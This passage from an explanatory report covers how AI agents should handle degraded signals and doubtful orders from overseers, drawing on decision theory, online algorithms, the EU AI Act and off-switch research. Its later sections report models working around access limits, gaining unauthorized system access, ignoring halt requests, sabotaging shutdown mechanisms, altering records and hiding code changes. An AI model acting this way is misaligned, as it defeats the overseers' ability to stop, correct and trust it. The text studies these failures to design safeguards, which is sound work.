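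Several of their proposed remedies are easy to try. An owner can rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and remove targets that reward fast approval. The owner can also plant known errors among the cases. If the shop plants 20 bad forecasts and the manager approves eight, the manager is catching only about 60%. In the deferral example, a reviewer that weak on all batches would not be worth asking. The owner can then improve the reviewer's conditions or change the rule. This monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

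### Responsibility in teams of agents

If every agent leaves the checking to another, none of them will raise a question with a person. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much of each goal to give up.

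The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two. More capable models do not always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts from the sepsis task. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to attempt a fix when they did. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points. This supports their explanation that responsibility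 had become diffuse, though the same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 points. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. The lead alone worked unevenly across models, and the combination was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks. Reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap. A rule that programmers must escalate any safety concern to the manager didn't either, perhaps because an agent that never tests the whole program has no concern to report.

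These experiments used only Claude models and did not involve degraded signals. But the same gap in responsibility could easily arise with a forecast. If one of the shop's agents fetches the forecast, a second places orders and a third tracks stock, each can do its job correctly while nobody compares the forecast with sales. The owner should give that comparison to one named agent and let it pause purchases. A named person should receive its escalations, with a substitute who knows the job. At Citigroup, by contrast, the substitute desk did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from internal trading desks.

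### The message, and what to do while waiting

Suppose the forecast is for another batch of bread to sell, but four of the last six batches went unsold. If the probability that the forecast had degraded was 1% before those six batches, it is now about 53%. In a useful message to the manager, the agent would give the recent record beside the normal one, the order awaiting a decision, and the gain or loss from each choice. It would also list what it has already checked and ask for information that only the manager is likely to have, such as whether a competitor has opened nearby. Finally, it needs to set a deadline and explain what it will do if nobody replies.

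The message should start with the most important fact, which in Citigroup's case was a total more than 7,000 times the intended one. If several orders depend on the same doubtful forecast, the agent should send one message and update it, so the manager doesn't have to work out that ten warnings have a single cause.

The best place for the agent's own recommendation is less obvious. Including it saves time, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that people tend to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. For expensive decisions, the agent can present the evidence and record the manager's answer before revealing its recommendation, though this extra step probably isn't worth the trouble for a batch of bread.

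The manager's reply must also control whether the order goes ahead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which is connected to the code that allows or blocks the action. The shop's harness should therefore hold the bread order until the manager approves it, instead of relying on the agent to wait.

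While it waits, the agent can collect more evidence and continue with products whose forecasts are sound. It can take steps that are easy to undo, such as reserving a delivery slot, but it should not add to the commitment in question. The shop loses almost nothing by holding back the bread order, because buying at a 53% probability of degradation would lose about 0.04 on average when c = 3.

But waiting is not always safe. A car standing at a dark intersection blocks other traffic, and fresh fish loses value by the hour. For each task, the designer has to choose a safe waiting state and a time limit after which the agent moves to it. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The agent should never treat silence as approval of an irreversible action, because requests stuck in a backlog would then be approved without review.

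### The legal duty to suspend use

In some cases EU law will require the owner to stop. The AI Act puts duties on organizations that use high-risk AI systems in their work, which it calls "deployers". Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. A shop's purchasing agent would probably fall outside both annexes.

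The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the provision, sets out what deployers must do:

- They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- They must monitor the system according to its instructions, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- If they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.
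- After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them.

Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force that summer postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The new date for Annex I systems is August 2, 2028. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, also requires the Commission to issue guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by September 2, 2027.

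The relevant risks are to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a purely financial loss would not trigger the duty to suspend. Article 26 sets no probability at which a deployer has "reason to consider" that a risk exists. A reviewer's confirmation that a hospital's model is missing patients is probably enough, but a single alert probably is not if five in six alerts of its kind are false. A deployer should write down in advance what evidence will lead it to suspend use and who has the authority to do so. Otherwise it will have to decide this after the first alert, while the system is still running.

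## What replaces the signal, and when to trust it again

When to stop relying on a degraded signal depends on how good the fallback is, because the work the signal supported still has to be done. A hospital still has to assess patients after it suspends a faulty sepsis model, and a shop that stops following a forecast must find another way to decide what to stock.

### Choosing a fallback

So far, the shop's agent has compared buying on the forecast with buying nothing. If it has another way to choose batches, it should stop using the forecast as soon as the alternative is likely to earn more. The table gives invented examples for c = 3, where q is again the probability that the forecast has degraded and each source recommends the same number of batches.

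| Fallback | Accuracy | Earnings per batch | Leave the forecast when q passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second forecaster | 85% | 0.40 | 17% |
| The shop's own sales records | 80% | 0.20 | 33% |
| Last good forecast, now a week old | 76% | 0.04 | 47% |
| Buying nothing | – | 0 | 50% |
| Buying nothing, if an empty shelf costs 0.5 | – | −0.50 | 92% |

With c = 1, the shop had no reason to give up even a degraded forecast when the alternative was to buy nothing. But if it can use its sales records instead, it should switch to them when q passes 33%. This is the same threshold as for c = 3, because the shop is choosing the more accurate of two sources.

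*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot may also cause harm by stopping at once if it is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object. It may first have to put down its load or hand over to a person.

The last good value is easy to store. In an example from Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a web application with an overloaded database returns stored or default values and tells users that some data are unavailable. How long a stored value remains useful depends on what it describes. Last week's bread order is still a fair guide, but the frozen LUNA price that Venus used was ten times too high within about four hours.

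A simple model, such as the average of the last four weeks' sales, has few inputs that can fail. A second forecaster may be more accurate, but the agent should judge it by its accuracy while the first one is bad. If both forecasters buy the same weather data, the second might be right 85% of the time overall but only 65% when those data are wrong. That is below the shop's break-even accuracy, so the agent should buy nothing.

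### Relying on a signal in part

Ordering half a batch halves both the gain and the loss. On average, it can't beat the better of a full order and no order, but it limits losses in a bad run and still produces outcomes. *Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice* (2025) found a similar pattern in update scheduling. Partly trusting the advice brought almost no gain, and the best rule was close to either fully adopting the advice or ignoring it.

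Blending works better for quantities. If two forecasts of bread sales have independent errors of about 10 loaves, their average has an error of about 7. If one forecast's error grows to 30, the equal average has an error of about 16, which is worse than using the good forecast alone. Giving the good forecast 90% of the weight reduces the error to 9.5. The weights therefore have to follow each source's recent accuracy.

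#### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed methods for shifting weight between sources when the best source changes over time. Their fixed-share algorithm first reduces the weight of each source according to its latest loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Next, each source gives a fraction α of its weight to the others. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) writes this second step, for K sources, as:

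new weight of a source = (1 − α) × its weight + α/(K − 1) × the total weight of the others

Suppose the shop starts with equal weights on its forecaster and its sales records, halves the weight of whichever is wrong, and sets α at 1%. Over the first 20 decisions, the forecaster is always right and the records are always wrong. Without the sharing step, the records' weight would fall to about one in a million. It would then take another 20 decisions, with the records always right and the forecaster always wrong, to make the weights equal again.

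With sharing, the records' weight never falls below about 2%. If the forecaster then fails and the records are right every time, their weight rises to 5%, 10%, 19%, 32%, 49% and 65% over six decisions. The forecaster also keeps at least 2%, so it can regain weight just as fast if it recovers.

A larger α speeds up these changes but leaves more weight on a bad source. At α = 10%, the records gain the majority of the weight after only two decisions, but a source that is always wrong keeps 18%. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) describes a version in which α = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian weighting and α = 1 gives a mixture with fixed weights.

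Herbster and Warmuth compare their methods with a switching plan chosen in hindsight. Suppose the loss per decision is at most 1, and the plan switches k times among n sources with a total loss of L. The total loss of one of their algorithms exceeds L by an amount of order k log n + k log(L/k), however long the sequence is.

### Limiting the damage from bad advice

Fixed share learns over many decisions, but some decisions come only once. Suppose the shop needs extra freezer space for an unknown number of days, and can hire a freezer for 1 a day or buy one for 100. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem. If an agent fully trusts a forecast that the need will be short, it could keep hiring with no limit on the total cost.

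*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2018) limits that cost with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower λ means more trust. If the forecast is for 100 days or more, the agent buys on day 100λ. Otherwise it buys on day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200.

| Forecast | Actual need | Agent's cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
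| Long | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Short | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

In general, the agent pays at most (1 + λ) times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and at most (1 + 1/λ) times that cost no matter how wrong the forecast is. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.2 changes these limits from 1.5 and 3 to 1.2 and 6. At λ = 1, the agent ignores the forecast and both limits are 2. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) proves that this tradeoff is the best possible. At λ = 0.5, a version that picks the buying day at random has limits of about 1.27 and 2.58 on its average cost.

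Forecasts are often only slightly wrong, and *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) gives a limit that rises gradually with the error. According to *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022), an agent that faces many similar decisions can also learn from experience a good value of λ, the parameter that sets how much it trusts the forecast.

#### Advice whose quality changes

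In some earlier models, every piece of advice had the same chance of being bad, so an algorithm could test the adviser for a while and then act on the estimated error rate. Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* that this fails if the adviser's accuracy changes later. At each step, their method follows the advice with probability τ and otherwise uses an ordinary algorithm that ignores it. Its guarantees hold for every stretch of decisions as well as the whole sequence.

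One example is a fast memory that must discard an item whenever it loads a new one. With room for 100 items and τ = 0.5, the average number of loads is at most about 4 times the minimum when the advice is perfect and 21 times when it is all bad, plus a fixed allowance. The ordinary algorithm's limit is about 10 times the minimum. A separate monitor can lower τ when it detects a fall in accuracy. At τ = 0.1, the limit is about 10 times the minimum with perfect advice and 12 times with all bad advice. The model still treats errors as independent, but a faulty feed often produces many related errors in a row.

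*A Switching Framework for Online Interval Scheduling with Predictions* (Antoniadis, Shahheidar and colleagues, 2025) studies a single, permanent switch. Its algorithm accepts or rejects bookings as they arrive and tries to fill as much time as possible. It follows predictions until it is certain they are imperfect, then uses an ordinary algorithm from then on. The best possible total is then at most θ times the algorithm's total, plus twice the length of the longest booking, where θ is the ordinary algorithm's worst-case ratio. A poor fallback therefore gives a poor guarantee, however promptly the agent switches. The trigger is also too sensitive for noisy signals. A shop that dropped its forecast after one error would drop even a healthy forecast after about ten purchases.

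### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, without proving it safe. They pair it with a simple, verified controller and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep or restore safety, not do the same job as the high-performance one.

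The monitor must switch to the simple controller while it can still prevent harm. Suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to brake. If the monitor checks twice a second, the robot can travel another metre before the next check, so the monitor must switch when an obstacle is within 3 metres. A larger margin would be safer but would interrupt the better controller more often. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the monitor return control to the better controller once the system is safe and stable.

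A shop could apply the same idea to its budget. If it has $1,000 and a fixed emergency order costs $700, the harness can reserve $700 and let the agent spend the other $300 on the forecast's recommendations. This works even if nobody notices that the forecast has degraded. Like a trading firm's order limits, the reserve prevents a disaster, but the shop can still lose money slowly.

### Graded authority

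An owner can also restrict an agent without stopping it completely. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, tested this with a trading agent that could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The test then introduced new market conditions. The agent's evaluation was still valid but didn't cover them, so the system restricted the agent to proposing simulated orders of up to $1,000, with human approval. It restored the agent's authority when the earlier conditions returned.

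How far to reduce authority depends on the policy as well as the evidence. In another test, a more risk-tolerant policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000 given the same evidence. Shajari also tested an order that the system had authorized before reducing the agent's authority, and the gateway rejected it because the authorization was out of date. All these tests used a simulated broker, and the program set the market conditions directly, so the tests don't show whether the system could recognize an unfamiliar market.

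In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that lowers an agent's authority faster than it raises it. The rule sets authority at one of six levels, using a score that combines trust, stability and risk. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, authority falls at once to the level the score supports. Authority rises one level only after the score exceeds that level's upper edge by 0.05 three times in a row.

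After a sudden decline, this rule cut authority two intervals sooner than a symmetric rule, which needed three readings to raise or lower authority. It also began restoring authority sooner, after 10.7 intervals compared with 17.1. This may be because it had cut authority to a lower level, where the next step up requires a lower score, so the earlier start doesn't prove that the rule restores full authority faster.

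The rule did badly when the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 intervals, because the score rarely fell by 0.10 at once. The agent had more authority than its score supported for 16 to 19 of 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger for a low score, however slowly it fell, but have not tested this.

### Evidence of recovery

An agent that has stopped using a signal may no longer see the outcomes it needs to judge whether the signal has recovered. This is less of a problem when those outcomes arrive whether or not the agent acts on the signal. For example, a trading program can run in what engineers call shadow mode, where it records a price forecast without acting on it, then compares it with the market price the next day.

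The shop sees outcomes only for the batches it buys, so its sample can be misleading. Suppose it falls back on its sales records, which are right 80% of the time and err independently of the forecast. It can then check the forecast only on batches that both sources recommended. On those batches, a degraded forecast appears to be right 86% of the time and a healthy one 97%, because the shop has already used the records to screen out most of the bad batches. The agent should therefore compare its result with 97%, not the usual 90%.

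If there are no usable outcomes, the agent can buy small trial batches. It can also look for evidence that the cause is gone, such as a supplier's confirmation that it has fixed a fault.

### Trial calls and the threshold for return

In software, a "circuit breaker" is a control that manages such trials, unlike the market pause of the same name. In Microsoft's description, a closed breaker lets a program's calls to a service through and counts failures. Too many failures open the breaker, which then blocks calls for a set time before becoming half-open and letting a few through. A set number of successes in a row closes it again, but a single failure reopens it and restarts the timer.

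In one set of example settings from Microsoft (2025), the breaker opens if 10% of calls fail within a 30-second window containing at least 100 calls, then waits 5 seconds before trying again. If the wait is too short, the breaker can keep switching back and forth, while if it is too long, calls stay blocked after the service has recovered. The wait can lengthen after each failed trial, and an administrator can reset the breaker by hand. A trial should last longer than any regular cycle in the fault, such as the five-minute cycle at Cloudflare.

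A breaker that counts only error messages will miss silent failures, so the shop has to count unsold batches instead. Requiring several successes in a row works less well for a forecast than for a server, because even a healthy forecast is wrong 10% of the time.

| Sales in a row required | Degraded forecast passes | Healthy forecast passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 5 | 8% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% |

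Repeated trials make an agent more likely to return to a signal that is still degraded. With five sales required, a degraded forecast has a 55% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The agent can reduce this risk by carrying q over from one trial to the next instead of starting a new count.

The threshold for resuming should be stricter than the one for stopping, and the gap between them must be wide enough that an ordinary error doesn't stop the agent again. With switching costs of 1, the shop's agent stops when q rises to 58% and resumes when it falls to 42%. But if it resumes at 42%, there is a 23% chance that the first batch won't sell, which would raise q to 74% and stop the agent again. If it waits until q is about 25%, one unsold batch raises q only to about 57%, just below the stopping threshold. Falling from 72% to about 25% takes five sales in a row.

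The owner can also require approval before the agent relies on a signal again. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes that an agent can lose autonomy without anyone's authorization, but that a person must authorize each increase. This makes sense when returning to a signal by mistake could do serious harm. For a shop with 300 forecasts, it could create a long queue, and each purchase missed while a healthy forecast waits for approval costs an average of 0.6.

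Some language models already withdraw trust faster than they restore it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much less often an agent paid to check a teammate's work. The more capable models checked a proven partner about 60% to 85% less often. After a failure, trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and a cluster of failures reduced it more than the same number spread out. This is sensible because a cluster is better evidence of degradation than isolated errors. But smaller models adjusted little or not at all, and many search agents keep querying a source they have judged useless. The owner should therefore put the rules for dropping a signal and returning to it in the harness.

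## When the doubtful signal comes from the agent's own overseer

Suppose the shop's manager has told the agent three times to stop buying a product, and each time the product would have sold. The agent would give less weight to a forecaster with that record. It can't discount the manager's orders in the same way, because it must follow them whatever the manager's record. An order also carries information, since a sensible manager usually has a reason for giving it. Several theorists have asked whether an agent that treats orders as information would still obey them.

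### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot with a plan and a human who can switch the robot off. The plan has a value U to the human, which the robot wants to maximize but doesn't know exactly. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and letting the human allow it or press the switch.

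A rational human who knows U allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Deferring therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so on average it is never worse than acting at once or switching off. In the shop's case with c = 3, suppose the agent wants to buy a batch with an 80% chance of selling. Buying at once earns 0.2 on average, while deferring to a manager who knows whether the batch will sell earns 0.8, because the manager blocks every bad batch. Even at a 99% chance of a sale, deferring earns 0.03 more than buying at once.

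This works only because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning hit the switch at random, leaving the switch exposed would never be better than the better of the other two options. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because a human who presses it is probably right that the plan is bad.

### When the human errs

The advantage of deferring shrinks, and can disappear, if the manager makes mistakes. The table assumes that the manager is equally accurate on good and bad batches and that asking is free.

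| Chance of a sale | Buy at once | Defer to a manager who is right 90% of the time | Manager's accuracy needed for deferring to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.66 | 57% |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 86% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 97% |

The more certain the agent is, the more accurate the manager has to be for the agent to have reason to defer. The calculation resembles the rule for when to escalate, except that acting without asking now includes disabling the switch, so the manager can't stop the agent afterward.

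Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This human allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, a manager would block 27% of the batches that would earn 1 but approve only 5% of those that would lose 3. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

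σ² × (average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's approval tracks the plan's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

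Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because the robot would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off between uncertainty and usefulness. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a human of limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. In the original game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

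### Can disobedience pay?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared two robots that receive a long series of orders from a human. One always obeys, and the other infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far and does what best satisfies them. The researchers proved that if the human sometimes errs and the robot's model is correct, the best inferring robot satisfies those preferences better than the obedient one. Many orders together reveal more about the preferences than the latest one does, so the inferring robot can recognize a mistaken order. In the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

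This advantage can vanish when the robot has the wrong model of the human. In simulations, the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant extra features were more obedient, and in the end still did better than the robot that always obeyed. The shop's agent could easily be missing a relevant feature. If it has no data on hygiene, and the manager orders a stop to purchases from a dairy that failed a hygiene inspection, the order will look like a mistake that loses the shop good sales.

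Milli and colleagues propose a check for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it tests whether its model, given only that order, would have chosen the same action. If the model often fails this test, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

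*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how the check can fail. Suppose a software fault makes the robot record a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, and after the trial period it may choose the bad action every time. If the good action was to shut down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey's main example is an error in the agent's goal. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent value the −50 outcome at +54. The agent then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the human orders. This leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add.

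Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the agent decides whether to follow it. If the shutdown is hard-coded, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which raises the average result to 0.9. But the result turns negative again if the agent can avoid the point where the human can shut it down. Rewarding the agent for shutting down didn't reliably fix this. A large reward made even an agent that was working properly shut down, and a reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned failed once there was a small benefit to avoiding the shutdown button.

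These games are invented, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, verified module that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. A harness can serve as this module, provided the agent can't bypass it.

### Published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Tool outputs rank below all three. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an instruction inside a tool output has no authority by default, so if a web page contains an instruction to send an email, the model should treat it as information rather than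 a command. This rule doesn't protect the model against false facts, such as a wrong price in a tool output, because it only covers instructions.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and therefore wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

Under the October 29, 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should use judgment where instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight" (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually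 decide as a decision already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. This largely rules out Milli's inferring robot, which acts on such predictions.

A new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag disagreements and any evidence of compromised oversight. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition also forbids the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

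Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasises character and judgment more but reaches a similar position on authority. It says Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information. Claude may trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of an unreliable website. If Claude has strong evidence that its chain of authority has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

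### What agents do when they meet a limit

Models don't always behave as these documents intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. In the other two, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The examples don't establish how often Claude does this, but they show that a capable agent may treat a limit as an obstacle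 to finishing its task.

An overseer can also give an agent false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. "You have no internet access" is a factual claim, even when it comes from an overseer, and an agent that sees evidence against it should stop and report the conflict. OpenAI's new Spec requires the model to treat side effects as real even if the task is described as a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

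#### Halt requests in the middle of a task

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents obey a request to stop. The agents had to check a server's disk space, memory and processor load, and then write a summary. After the first or second command, a notice told them to issue no further commands and return control to their operator. The notice appeared either in the output of the agent's last command or as a message in the conversation.

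GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, did not stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in the command output. When it came as a message, they mentioned it in all 20 runs but still finished the task, and usually reported the halt request only afterwards. In a later test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini again never stopped.

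The results for notices in command output are hard to interpret as disobedience. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction in a tool output has no authority by default, so a model that ignores one may be following those rules. The 20 runs with a message in the conversation are better evidence of disobedience, because the models read the notice and continued anyway. Munirathinam also cites 2025 work by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Newer models may behave differently, so an owner has to test the model in use.

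Munirathinam then had the harness scan each tool result for the halt notice and end the run when it found one. This rule stopped all 120 runs across six models, as it was designed to do, and caused no false stops in 60 runs without a notice. When the harness left the decision to the agents, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those were Gemini's. But under the harness rule, anyone who can write the notice into a tool result can stop the agent. To prevent this, an owner could require the notice to be signed or send it through a separate channel.

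### An asymmetric rule

The rules from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest a general policy for an agent that doubts its overseer. It may pause, refuse to continue and report its doubts, but it may not carry out a plan of its own. If it is ordered to stop, it should do so at once and raise any objection afterwards, since stopping on a forged or mistaken order usually causes only a delay. If it doubts an order to act, it should pause and verify the order first.

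One argument for this policy is that orders look wrong to an agent both when its overseer is faulty and when its own model is. Suppose the overseer gives 1,000 orders, of which 20 are mistakes. The agent objects to 18 of the mistakes, but also to 5% of the sound orders, or 49, so only 27% of its objections are correct. If it overrode the overseer every time it objected, it would prevent 18 mistakes and make 49 new ones. If it paused and asked instead, the overseer would have 67 questions to answer and could still correct the 18 mistakes.

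People can also see a pause and reverse it, while an agent acting on its own judgment may hide what it does. In case studies of models that acted against instructions, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a person to act for them. The policy also limits what an attacker can gain, because somebody who convinces the agent that its overseer has been compromised can only make it stop.

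#### Objections

Pausing can do harm, for example when a robot is holding a load, so the agent needs permission to take the few steps needed to reach a safe state. This permission is an exception to the ban on independent action, so it should cover only those steps.

Reporting is useless if the report goes to the person under suspicion, such as a manager stealing the shop's stock. The owner can name a second recipient beforehand, much as trading firms have a risk function independent of the trading desk. Without a second recipient, the agent would have to choose an outsider to contact. That is already a form of independent action, and it might expose private data because of a misunderstanding.

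A malicious overseer is harder to deal with, because a passive agent may fail to prevent a harm that it could have stopped. The agent can refuse to help, but the overseer can turn to another person or program. Under the asymmetric rule, some of these harms go unprevented in exchange for protection against agents that are wrong about their overseers. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often overseers are malicious and how often agents misjudge them, and nobody has good figures for either.

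The rule also becomes more wasteful as agents become more reliable. If the shop's agent were right in 95% of its disputes with the manager, pausing each time would mostly waste time. The owner can measure how often the agent is right by recording each dispute and having someone other than the manager judge it. If overriding a sound order does three times as much harm as overriding a mistaken one does good, the agent needs to be right in more than 75% of disputes before overriding does more good than harm. A good record on bread orders could justify giving the agent more freedom with them, but it would be weak evidence about a claim that the manager's account had been hijacked, because such cases are too rare to build up a record.
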